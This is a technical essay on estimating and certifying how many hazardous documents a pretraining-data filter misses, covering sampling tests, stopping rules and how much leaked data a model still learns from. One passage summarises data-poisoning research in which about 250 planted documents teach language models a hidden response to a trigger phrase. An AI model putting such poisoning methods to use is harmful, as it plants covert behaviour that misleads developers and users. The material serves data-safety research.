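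Almost all random expert labels go to documents that the model and the experts agree are harmless. The developer does much better by sending experts every document that the model marks. A 95% claim then requires a clean sample of about 640,000 documents, but the experts would read only about 640 of them, instead of 576,000.

This saving depends on the model's sensitivity to the kinds of document that the filter missed. If sensitivity is 78% instead of 90%, the share of hazardous documents that the developer can claim to have found falls only from 95% to about 94%. If the developer measured sensitivity on the wrong kind of document and it is really 30%, the same clean result supports a claim of only 86%.

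### The four methods compared

The table gives approximate figures for the running example and a claim of about 95% recall where a method can support one.

| Method | Labels needed | Assumption | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by score | 20,000 expert labels in the top million and about 575,000 in the rest | Every document has a known chance of selection; reading fewer low-scoring documents means assuming they contain few misses | A hazardous document turns up in the low-scoring sample, but a small sample will probably miss it |
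| Capture and recapture | Expert labels on samples of what each search flagged, perhaps tens of thousands | The searches miss documents independently | Usually it doesn't, until a different kind of search finds many new documents |
| Planted documents | At least 59 planted documents, with no labels from the corpus | The filter finds real documents as easily as planted ones | The filter misses a planted document; kinds that nobody planted stay hidden |
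| Model labels checked by experts | About 640,000 model labels, 640 expert labels and a set of known hazardous documents | The model's sensitivity is the same for the documents that the filter missed | Experts find hazardous documents among those the model cleared, which takes a very large sample |

Capture-recapture and planted documents are most useful before the final sample, while the developer can still change the filter. The final sample should come from the documents the revised filter does not flag.

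## Deciding when to stop searching

A developer usually searches a corpus more than once. After the first pass, it may lower the filter's threshold, retrain the classifier on what it has found, add keywords or cover another language. Each round finds more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones, so eventually another round isn't worth running. The table divides the running example into rounds, each with a lower threshold than the last. Round 3 is the filter from the earlier sections.

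| Round | Flagged so far | Hazardous documents found so far | Harmless documents lost per extra hazardous one | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 75,000 | 26 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 million | 90,000 | 266 | 90% |
| 3 | 10 million | 98,000 | 499 | 98% |
| 4 | 11 million | 99,500 | 666 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 50 million | 99,800 | 130,000 | 99.8% |

The values in the last column are unknown during a real search. If developers could see them, most would stop after round 4. Developers can estimate the third and fourth columns by having people judge a sample of each round's newly flagged documents, but this is hard by round 5 because fewer than 8 in a million of those documents are hazardous.

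Researchers have proposed many stopping rules, mostly for lawsuits and for systematic reviews, in which scientists try to collect every study on a question. In both, people read documents in ranked order, with each round being a batch of documents. Lewis and colleagues distinguish heuristic rules from certification rules. Heuristic rules rely on patterns that most searches follow, while certification rules use a random sample to guarantee a level of recall with a stated confidence.

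### Stopping when the finds dry up

The simplest heuristic is to stop after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested a cutoff of 50 on 21 collections of scientific abstracts, aiming to find 95% of the relevant ones. In 39% of searches, it found fewer than that.

Some heuristics use arbitrary numbers. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and Yang and colleagues say this led to an "odd fixation" on 2,399 among e-discovery lawyers. The number then became part of a rule to stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found.

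Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), propose a more careful heuristic called the knee method:

1. Plot the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens.
2. Draw a straight line from the start of the curve to its latest point, and find where the curve is farthest from this line. That point is the knee.
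3. Divide the average yield before the knee by the average yield after it, adding one to the number found after the knee so that it is never zero.
4. Stop if the ratio is at least 6 and people have read at least 1,000 documents. If they have found fewer than 150 relevant documents, the ratio has to be higher.

Cormack and Grossman tested the knee method on 555 search topics in eight collections, aiming for at least 70% recall. Depending on the collection, it reached that target on 93% to 100% of topics. Their budget method also requires reading a minimum number of documents, equal to ten times the size of the collection divided by the number of relevant documents found so far. The search therefore continues longer when it has found very little. The budget method was slightly more reliable than the knee method but required more reading. Yang and colleagues separately tested both methods with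 a 70% target. On average, the knee method took 2.4 times as much review effort as stopping at the ideal moment, and the budget method took 4.0 times as much.

If each round in the table is one point on the curve, the knee method stops after round 2, because the yield fell from 37,500 hazardous documents per million in round 1 to 3,750 per million in round 2, a ratio of 10. The budget method also stops there, because its minimum is only about 111,000 documents. Recall at that point is 90%, above the 70% target for both methods.

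Now suppose the filter has the blind spot described at the start, so that 200,000 hazardous documents, rather than 2,000, remain beyond its reach after round 3. The first two rounds look the same, so both methods still stop after round 2, but recall is now 30%. A flat curve shows only that this kind of search has little left to find. Lowering the threshold of an English-language classifier may find almost nothing more, while adding a second language makes the curve steep again. When the curve flattens, the developer should therefore try a different kind of search before stopping.

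### Estimating how much is left

Other heuristics estimate the number of relevant documents that nobody has read. Yang and colleagues' Quant rule does this by adding up the classifier's predicted probabilities, as described earlier:

estimated recall = sum of probabilities over the documents read / sum of probabilities over all documents

The numerator of the recall estimate could be the number of relevant documents reviewers have found, since they have already labelled everything they read. Yang and colleagues got better results by using the model's probabilities for those documents instead, probably because a systematic error in the model then affects both the numerator and the denominator. The Quant rule stops the review when estimated recall reaches the target. QuantCI is more cautious and stops it only when the lower end of an approximate 95% interval reaches the target.

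Tests of both rules covered 45 categories of news articles, with ten starting documents for each. With a 90% target, final recall typically differed from the target by about 22 percentage points under Quant and 14 under QuantCI. QuantCI took less review effort than the knee method at a 50% target, but more at 90%. Quant tended to stop too late when a category was easy to recognise. It tended to stop too early when a category was hard, because the classifier gave most documents in that category low probabilities. Stopping too early is the worse error for a hazardous-data filter, and a hazardous document that the classifier can't recognise adds almost nothing to the estimate of how many are left.

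Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, work from the ranking instead of the probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Read the top 2.5% of the ranking and record how often relevant documents turn up.
2. Fit a falling curve to that rate and extend it over the unread documents. The area under the extended part is the expected number of relevant documents left.
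3. Treat the actual number left as random, with a Poisson distribution around that average, and take a value near the top of its likely range.
4. Add this to the number already found. Stop if the number found is at least the target share of the total, and otherwise read another 2.5% and repeat.

With a recall target of 90%, the preferred version reached an average recall of 95.5% on 30 medical reviews and required reading 15% of the documents. It met the target in 27 of the 30 reviews. In the other three, a long run of irrelevant documents came before the last relevant ones, so the fitted curve fell too fast. A version that used a power law curve instead met the target in every review but required reading 28% of the documents.

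The method depends heavily on a good ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam also tested it on rankings of varying quality that teams had submitted to a public evaluation. On average, the preferred version met the 90% target in only 35% of cases, while the power-law version met it in 84%. Users can set a confidence level, but lowering it from 80% to 20% reduced the share of successful reviews only from 90% to 87%. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam warn that this setting is not the probability of reaching the target.

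Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained software by trial and reward to decide when to stop searching. The same trained model can work with several recall targets. This kind of training requires past searches whose true recall is known, and a developer is unlikely to have any for hazardous data in a web-scale corpus.

All these estimates of what is in the unread documents are based on the ones people have read. They can help a developer decide whether to run another round of the same kind of search, but they can't support a claim about recall, because hazardous documents that the search consistently misses would not change them.

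### Searching until a hidden sample turns up

Cormack and Grossman's target method does come with a guarantee. To apply it to a filter, the developer hides ten randomly drawn hazardous documents from everyone working on the search, then runs rounds of searching until the filter has flagged all ten. If recall were below 70%, each hidden document would have less than a 70% chance of being flagged, so the chance of flagging all ten would be below 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. The developer can therefore claim at least 70% recall with more than 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues point out that nine documents would be enough for that claim, and that ten support a claim of 74%.

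The search usually continues well past its target, because the last of ten randomly chosen relevant documents is on average 10/11, or 91%, of the way through all the relevant documents in the order the search finds them. Cormack and Grossman measured a similar average recall, between 88% and 94%, in each of the eight collections. The method reached 70% recall on at least 96% of topics in seven collections, but on only 89% in the eighth. That collection had 249 topics, so the shortfall is too large to be chance, and the test must have departed from the proof's assumptions in some way.

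The method requires reviewers to read many documents when relevant ones are rare. On one set of news topics, they would have had to read an average of about 134,000 documents, compared with 3,900 for the knee method. To claim 95% recall with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 hidden documents and about 590,000 random labels to find them, as in a direct test of recall. Unlike a direct test, the method draws the sample before the search and uses it to decide when to stop.

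If even one of the 59 documents is mislabelled, and is really harmless and about an unrelated subject, the developer may have to lower the threshold so far to catch it that the filter removes most of the corpus. It is well worth having several experts check the 59 documents before the search begins, since this takes little effort.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose drawing the sample near the end of the search. When a heuristic suggests that the search is nearly complete, people stop reading in ranked order and read unread documents at random. After each one, they work out the smallest number of relevant documents that must have been unread when sampling began if recall is still below the target:

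smallest number = (found before sampling + found in the sample) / target recall − found before sampling + 1, rounded down

They then calculate how likely the sample would be to contain so few relevant documents if that many had been unread when sampling began. The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a limited pool without putting anything back. If the probability is below 5%, they stop.

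One of the test collections had 47 relevant abstracts out of 5,999. The search passed 95% recall when it had found 45, with 5,029 abstracts unread. To stop, the reviewers had to rule out that three or more relevant abstracts remained. They would have needed to read a random sample of about 3,200 of the 5,029, even if none in the sample were relevant. For the 98,000 documents in the running example, the test requires the same 576,000 clean documents as the elusion test described earlier.

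Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested a stopping rule based on random sampling, with a target of 95% recall at 95% confidence. It missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved reviewers 15% of the reading on average. A second version skips the random sampling and treats the most recently read documents as a random sample. It missed the target in 1% of runs and saved 17% of the reading. This version is safe only if those documents are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones, which is usually true of a good ranking but false if many of the relevant documents are in the ranking's blind spot.

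### Why testing after every round breaks the guarantee

Suppose a developer draws a new sample of 576,000 unflagged documents after each round and stops the first time a sample contains nothing hazardous. Each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a filter whose recall is below 95%. But if recall stays just below 95% for ten rounds, the chance that at least one of the ten tests passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Because of this problem, called sequential bias, the developer would report 95% confidence for a procedure that can be wrong 40% of the time. Recall usually rises from round to round, so the real error rate will often be lower, but the developer cannot know how much lower.

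*Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) explains that a classifier's measured performance moves above and below its true performance as people retrain it, so people who stop at the first good result are more likely to stop when the measurement is too high. The paper adds that several e-discovery products make this mistake too easy, because they display a graph of estimated performance that changes as people label more training data.

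In a simple example from Lewis and colleagues, every document in a collection is relevant and reviewers aim to find half of them. If the reviewers hide a random sample of ten documents and stop when they have found five of those, their estimated recall is 50%, but their true recall averages only 45%. The gap shrinks as the sample grows but never disappears.

Legal teams often make this mistake while trying to be careful. They search until they stop finding relevant documents, then sample the unread ones. If the sample contains anything relevant, they add it to the search tool's training data, continue searching and test again later. Using the sample to improve the search is sensible, but each new test is another chance to pass by luck.

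Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally account for repeated testing. They consider this a minor problem in practice because fewer than 5% of their runs missed the recall target. But in some runs, random sampling began only after recall had passed 95%, so those runs could not fail. The failure rate among the other runs must therefore have been higher than the overall rate of 3.3%.

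### Keeping the guarantee

Bagdouri and colleagues recommend separating the search from the test. The developer can search by any method, check its progress as often as it likes, and stop for any reason. After committing to a final filter, it chooses a sample size, draws a new random sample and tests the filter once. Errors in the earlier checks may cause the filter to fail this test, but they can't make a pass misleading.

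Choosing the sample size last lets a filter that is well above the target pass with a smaller sample. Bagdouri and colleagues therefore treat the labels used to train a classifier and those used to test it as one budget. At first, extra training saves more test labels than it uses in training labels. Once the classifier stops improving much, further training only increases the total number of labels needed.

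A developer that may want a second attempt if it fails the final test can set a schedule in advance and divide the 5% error allowance between the tests. If it gave the first test 4% and the second 1%, the first would need about 618,000 clean documents and the second about 884,000 new ones, compared with 576,000 for a single test. Dimm's test with a growing sample, described earlier, also sets its limits for every stage in advance.

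Lewis and colleagues found a way to check after every round without losing the guarantee. If all the hazardous documents are listed in the order in which the search finds them, recall reaches 95% at a fixed place in the list. This place is a quantile, and the developer can estimate it from a hidden random sample of the documents, just as they could use a random sample of people to estimate the height that 95% of a population is below. The developer decides before the search how many of the hidden documents the filter must find, and stops as soon as the filter has found that many.

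For r hidden documents and a recall target t, the required number is the smallest j for which:

sum of C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k), for k from 0 to j − 1, is at least 0.95

This is the chance that fewer than j of the hidden documents come before the point where recall reaches t. If that chance is at least 95%, a search that has found j of them has passed the target with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues call this the quantile binomial confidence bound, or QBCB. The target method is the special case where j equals r. The table gives the numbers for 95% recall at the prevalence in the running example. The last column assumes that the developer can stop at any point, not only at the end of a large round.

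| Hidden hazardous documents | Random labels needed to find them | Stop when the filter has found | Average recall at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 590,000 | 59 | 98.3% |
| 93 | 930,000 | 92 | 97.9% |
| 153 | 1.53 million | 150 | 97.4% |
| 311 | 3.11 million | 302 | 96.8% |

A person, a classifier or a language model can do the searching, but the hidden documents must not influence it. If the developer reads the hidden documents that the filter missed and adds their vocabulary to the keyword list, the filter will find those documents but not necessarily others like them. The developer can prevent this by giving the hidden documents to someone outside the project, who says only "continue" or "stop" after each round.

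The list also has to keep its order, which is a problem if a retrained classifier no longer flags a document that an earlier version flagged. The developer can solve this by removing every document flagged in any round. To use only the latest classifier, the developer needs a final test on a new sample.

### What it costs to go too far

Lewis and colleagues show that exceeding the recall target, which researchers had often treated as a bonus, can require reviewing many more documents, because the last relevant ones tend to be far apart in the ranking. A party that has to hand over 80% of its relevant documents may also prefer not to give its opponent 90%.

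A test of QBCB used nine categories in a collection of about 161,000 news articles, with a target of 80% recall at 95% confidence. For that target, the smallest possible hidden sample has 14 relevant documents, and the search must find all of them before stopping. In one category, the worst of 100 searches with 14 hidden documents required about 152,000 document readings, nearly the size of the collection. In another, the worst search with 14 hidden documents required 14 times as many readings as the worst with 30. For most categories, a larger sample reduced the maximum number of readings because the search could stop without finding the last few hidden documents.

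An exception that matters for hazardous data was a rare category that was easy to recognise. The smallest sample required the least reviewing there, because reviewers had to read about 410 random articles to find each relevant one and the search ended quickly anyway. In the running example, each extra hidden document takes about 10,000 random labels, so a developer that counted only labels would have a good reason to use 59 hidden documents.

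But filtering too far also removes useful data. With 59 hidden documents, the filter has a 26% chance of still missing at least one after round 4. The developer would then have to run round 5, which removes 39 million more documents to find 300 hazardous ones. With 311 hidden documents, the filter has about a 90% chance of passing after round 3 and is almost certain to pass by round 4. Using 311 hidden documents instead of 59 means labeling about 2.5 million more documents, but it avoids a one in four risk of losing 3.9% of the corpus.

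Whether that is a good trade depends on which documents would be lost. O'Brien and colleagues' models performed only slightly worse on most general benchmarks, so losing another 3.9% might do little harm overall. But the harmless documents that a filter flags tend to resemble the hazardous ones. If the filter is aimed at biological weapons, many of them will be about ordinary biology, and the trained model may be noticeably worse at that subject.

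Recent work questions whether a search should have a recall target at all. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, consider searches that people make in order to reach a decision, such as whether to apply for a patent. Their rule is to read the next document only if:

chance that it contains useful evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

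The value of knowing the truth is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the searcher knew the answer for certain. In the patent test, one earlier document describing the invention is enough to show that an application should fail. Under one of the test's cost settings, searchers using the simplest version of the rule would have read an average of 3.4 documents and made the right decision 89% of the time. With QBCB, they would have read 2,148 and always been right, but the extra reading would have cost more than the better decisions were worth. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) also proposes stopping when there is enough evidence for a decision, regardless of recall.

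A developer can't stop after finding a few hazardous documents, because every one it misses stays in the training data. It can still compare how many hazardous and harmless documents each round would remove. If it would give up as many as 10,000 harmless documents to remove one hazardous document, round 4 is worth doing even though recall is already 98%, because it removes only 666 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Round 5 would remove 130,000 for each hazardous one, so the developer should stop after round 4. The right limit depends on how much a model would learn from the hazardous documents that remain.

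## Setting the recall target by what missed data still teaches

A recall target sets how many hazardous documents a filter may miss, but the developer cares about how much a model would learn from them. In the running example, 2,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents stay in the training data. The table shows three simple ways a model's hazardous ability might grow with the number of hazardous documents it trains on. It gives ability as a share of what the model would learn from all 100,000.

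| How ability grows | Ability left at 98% recall | Recall needed to keep ability below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of documents | 2% | Just over 90% |
| By the same amount each time the number doubles | 66% | 99.998% |
| Not at all until there are 5,000 documents | 0% | Just over 95% |

98% recall is ample on the first and third curves but nearly useless on the second, where the model learns the most from the first few documents. Experiments that use Spanish, medicine and chess as harmless substitutes for hazardous knowledge give some idea of which curve to expect.

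### How much a small leak teaches

Shilov and colleagues measured such a curve in the Spanish experiment described earlier. Their stories contained 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in Spanish. They trained 64-million-parameter models on all the English text and varying amounts of the Spanish text, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish (its average error in predicting the next token). Even a few missed Spanish stories lowered the loss sharply, as in the second curve in the table.

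Part of that steepness comes from using loss as the measure. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering loss from 10 to 9, where a model is close to guessing, takes far less data than lowering it from 3 to 2. A model whose loss has just dropped sharply may still be unable to write a Spanish sentence, so the curve for useful ability could be less steep at the start.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, provide a formula that takes account of what a model learns from the rest of its corpus. They trained chess models on recorded games and removed a share of the training signal for one skill, getting out of check. The formula uses odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If f is the share of the skill's training signal that remains, which for a filter is one minus recall, then:

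odds after filtering = f × odds with all of the skill's data + (1 − f) × odds with none of it

The last term is there because a model can learn part of a skill from other data. Early in training, chess models that had never received the signal for escaping check had about 13% of the odds of fully trained ones. Later this fell to about 1.5%, because the fully trained models improved faster. Putting these two figures into the formula gives the odds after filtering, as a share of the odds without it:

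| Recall | Less advanced model | More advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 98% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 99.8% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 13% | 1.5% |

Raising recall from 98% to 100% more than halves the odds for the more advanced model, but lowers them only slightly for the less advanced one, because most of its remaining ability comes from other data.

Whether cutting the odds of a correct answer to 3.5% of their original value is enough depends on how good the unfiltered model would have been. If the unfiltered model would have answered correctly half the time, the filtered model does so about 3% of the time. If the unfiltered model would have been right 99% of the time, its odds would have been 99 to 1, and 3.5% of those odds still gives a correct answer 77% of the time. So even on the same curve, a recall that is ample for a skill the model would barely have learned can be far too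 low for one it would have mastered.

The formula closely fitted the chess skill and a 7-billion-parameter language model's knowledge of capital cities. Its predicted odds for six skills in other domains were off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 in five cases and about 5.5 in the sixth. The formula also applies to single test positions, and when Marosi and Antal averaged over many, the effect of filtering on the logarithm of the odds was only 55% to 67% as large. Their result for the programming language Rust is easier to compare with a real filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only 3% of the usual Rust text, which is what a filter with 97% recall would leave, scored 52% on a Rust test. An unfiltered model scored 76%, so the filtering removed less than a third of the score.

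### Confining what the missed data teaches

A developer can also change the curve. Shilov and colleagues did this with a training method called Selective Gradient Masking, which has four steps:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the Spanish experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
2. When the model trains on text labelled Spanish, update only the reserved part. When it trains on text confidently labelled English, switch the reserved part off, so that the model learns to do without it.
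3. Let unlabelled text, which includes the Spanish that the filter missed, update the whole network.
4. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

Once the reserved part of the network had begun to specialise in Spanish, the Spanish text that the labelling had missed mostly updated that part rather than the rest of the network. The last step then deleted what the reserved part had learned.

To measure how much Spanish was left, Shilov and colleagues compared the final model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When the filter missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the final model had the same loss as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens. The missed text therefore had less than 1% of its normal effect. An ordinary filter would need about 99.87% recall to do as well as this method did with 80%.

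Missed text had less effect in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because most of its words are different. In a second experiment, the team used masking to try to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and the model also lost some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. On those subjects, it was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less computation. The equivalent reduction was 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 67% for one that also removed the neighbouring subjects. On general knowledge, masking was equivalent to training with about 5% less computation. Masking may be worth using when a developer doubts its filter's recall, but the Spanish result doesn't justify assuming a hundredfold reduction for hazardous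 biology.

### Wrong labels and cautious thresholds

Rathi and Radford tested how labelling errors affect their medical filter by randomly flipping some of its labels. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its labels would raise that to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but mattered less when the filter was already poor. This again suggests that the first data a filter misses does the most damage.

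But random flips let through a little text on every medical topic, whereas a real filter tends to miss one kind of text almost entirely, such as pages in another language. A model trained on data from a real filter might therefore know a great deal about one part of the domain and nothing about most of it. The flips also removed harmless text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lower recall.

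Rathi and Radford found a partial remedy in a lower threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the harmless text that remains. As models grew, the more aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of poor medical ability and good general ability, although general ability also suffered. The researchers conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the threshold is low and the model is large. Their evidence for bad classifiers is indirect, however, because it comes from varying the threshold of their best one.

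A low threshold removes less useful data when the filter removes tokens instead of whole documents. If a long biology article contains one medical paragraph, a document filter must either discard the article or keep the paragraph, while a token filter can remove only the paragraph. Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter on 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same medical loss, token filtering consistently did less harm to performance on biology.

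The difference was larger in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about a thirtieth of the computation to match the document-filtered model's medical loss, and less than a 7,000th to match the token-filtered model's. If a developer can filter only whole documents, even a high recall for documents may therefore leave too much hazardous text in place.

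### Does the share or the number of missed documents matter?

A recall target also depends on whether a model's ability increases with the share of hazardous data in the corpus or with the number of hazardous documents. Suppose two developers use filters with 98% recall. One has a corpus with 100,000 hazardous documents, and the other has a corpus ten times as large with 1 million. After filtering, the hazardous share is the same in both, but the first filter has missed 2,000 hazardous documents and the second has missed 20,000.

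In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with image generators. They trained seven versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, each on a different collection, and generated 10,000 images with each version. Nine in ten prompts were meant to elicit something unsafe, such as violence or nudity, and an automated judge labelled the results.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
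|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000, with repeats | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000, with repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images in a smaller collection raised unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 26.2%. Cutting the collection from 8 million to 1 million images while keeping the share of unsafe images at 1.2% made no significant difference. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe outputs depend on the share of unsafe images rather than their number, at least for collections of a million images or more.

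Every model trained for the same number of steps, or about 25.6 million image views, so a model given a million images trained on each one about eight times as often as a model given 8 million. A higher unsafe share also meant more views of unsafe images, so the team trained another model with a 0.6% share for twice as long. This doubled the views of unsafe images but raised unsafe outputs only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 percentage points. The result supports their conclusion, but it is a single comparison at a low share.

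Even when the training set contained no images judged unsafe, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe. One explanation is that the judge had missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues checked this training set with three other judges, and a majority called only 1% of the images unsafe. The team considers this far too little to explain the outputs, but that argument is weak, because in their own experiment, making 1.2% of the training images unsafe had raised the share of unsafe outputs by four percentage points.

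Their retraining experiment is more convincing. When they kept only images that all four judges called safe, unsafe outputs fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Some of that drop may have had other causes, because the stricter selection lowered the rate only from 15.3% to 13.8% in smaller collections of equal size. Missed images that the other judges could recognise therefore seem to account for between 1.5 and 3 percentage points of the original rate. The model may produce most of the remaining unsafe outputs by combining things it learned from safe images. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%, a reduction that higher recall could not have achieved.

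### Why a fixed number of documents can be enough

In experiments with language models, however, the number of documents needed to teach a behavior stayed nearly constant as the models and their training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents meant to teach models a simple hidden response to a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

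The two results may differ because of what the models had to learn. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does not contradict what the planted documents teach. An image generator trains on both safe and unsafe pictures of people fighting, and the balance between them affects what it draws when given a prompt about a fight. Training time also differed. The larger language models trained for longer, so adding ordinary text did not reduce the number of times they trained on the planted documents. In the image experiment, the model trained on each image fewer times when the collection was larger.

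The amount a model has to learn from the missed data probably matters as well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of the training data, even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall error most by learning common patterns in web text, and biographies become worth storing only when they are frequent enough. Larger models needed a smaller share. A trigger and its response take up very little capacity, so this limit would hardly affect them.

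If this explanation is right, a hazardous capability could depend on both the number of hazardous documents and their share of the training data. A model might learn one short, distinctive fact from a fixed number of documents, while a broad technical skill might require a larger share of the data. Casper and colleagues similarly observed that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion. But the planted documents all taught the same thing, which natural documents on a hazardous topic seldom do. Anthropic, which took part in the study, also describes the result as applying to simple, low-stakes behaviours, so the number 250 is not an estimate of how many hazardous documents are dangerous.

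If the target is to miss fewer than 250 hazardous documents, a filter needs recall above 99.75% when there are 100,000 such documents and above 99.975% when there are a million. To confirm that fewer than 250 remain among 990 million unflagged documents, the developer would need a random sample of about 12 million with no hazardous documents in it. Even a filter that had missed only 58 would have at most an even chance of passing this test. A developer worried about a single short fact will probably do better to search for that fact in many different ways than to raise the recall target for the whole domain.

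### When only part of the bad data is known

If a developer learns after training that the filter missed some documents, retraining without them still leaves in any others that nobody has found. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In one test, they altered 1% of the training images so that the classifier mislabelled any picture with a certain small mark. In another, they swapped labels between two classes.

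Retraining without 80% of the altered images did not remove the effect, so a filter with 80% recall would have failed here too. In the first test, an existing method that weakens the parameters that matter most for the known bad examples removed the effect of the mark when the researchers had identified only 10% of the altered images. But it reduced the classifier's overall accuracy and failed completely on the swapped labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later reported success with 10% of the bad data identified, using a method that resets some of the parameters most closely tied to the bad data and then retrains the model on the remaining data.

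These methods are a poor substitute for recall in a hazardous-data filter. Goel and colleagues assumed that the known bad examples were a random sample of all the bad examples, whereas a filter finds the documents that are easiest to recognise. Hazardous documents found by reading a random sample of the corpus would meet this assumption, but in the running example a developer would have to read about a million documents to find 100 of them.

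The documents a filter did find can also help during training. To suppress medical learning, Glarou and Jaggi followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical part of the text they had filtered out. The model also became worse at medical text outside that set, which suggests the method might counteract some of what a model learns from missed documents. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the number of missed documents, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

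Their results also show how little text a filtered model may need to catch up. A billion-parameter model trained on filtered data without suppression matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after further training on about 100,000 tokens of such papers, roughly the length of a novel. With suppression, the model needed about 2.1 million tokens. The papers were concentrated at the end of training, and the model may have been learning their style as well as their content. It would probably learn less from the same amount of text scattered through billions of tokens. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small number of missed tokens as harmless when they come from dense technical documents.

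### Giving some documents more weight

Ordinary recall counts every hazardous document equally. Weighted recall gives more weight to documents that would teach a model more:

weighted recall = total weight of hazardous documents found / total weight of all hazardous documents

In the image experiment's unfiltered collection, weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that unsafe images added to the output rate. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Suppose one filter misses a tenth of the weapons and drugs images, another misses a tenth of the nudity images, and both find all other unsafe images. The second has slightly higher recall (97.2% versus 96.3%), but if effects are proportional within each category, the images it misses add more than twice as much to the output rate.

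Copies need particular care because models usually learn a fact only after seeing it several times. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned facts from natural text if they had seen them eight times or fewer, and that most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In the running example, recall is 98% whether the 2,000 missed documents state 2,000 different facts once each or consist of 20 documents with 100 copies each. A similar model would probably learn few of the facts in the first case, but could learn most of the content in the second.

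A fact that appears in many documents therefore needs higher recall than a rare one. If a model learns little from eight exposures, the recall needed to leave no more than eight is 1 − 8/n, where n is the number of documents that state the fact:

| Documents that state the fact | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.92% |

Eight exposures is not a safe limit for every model. Larger models tend to need fewer to learn a fact, while the small model in the biography experiment learned almost nothing from thousands. The calculation still helps find the facts that need the most attention, which are often the most widely copied.

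A filter usually gives near-identical copies similar scores, so it tends to find all of them or miss all of them. It is therefore worth searching for copies of every hazardous document that turns up, but searching for exact matches isn't enough. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that exact-match counts understate how often a model has seen a sentence, because they miss copies with a different quotation mark or line break.

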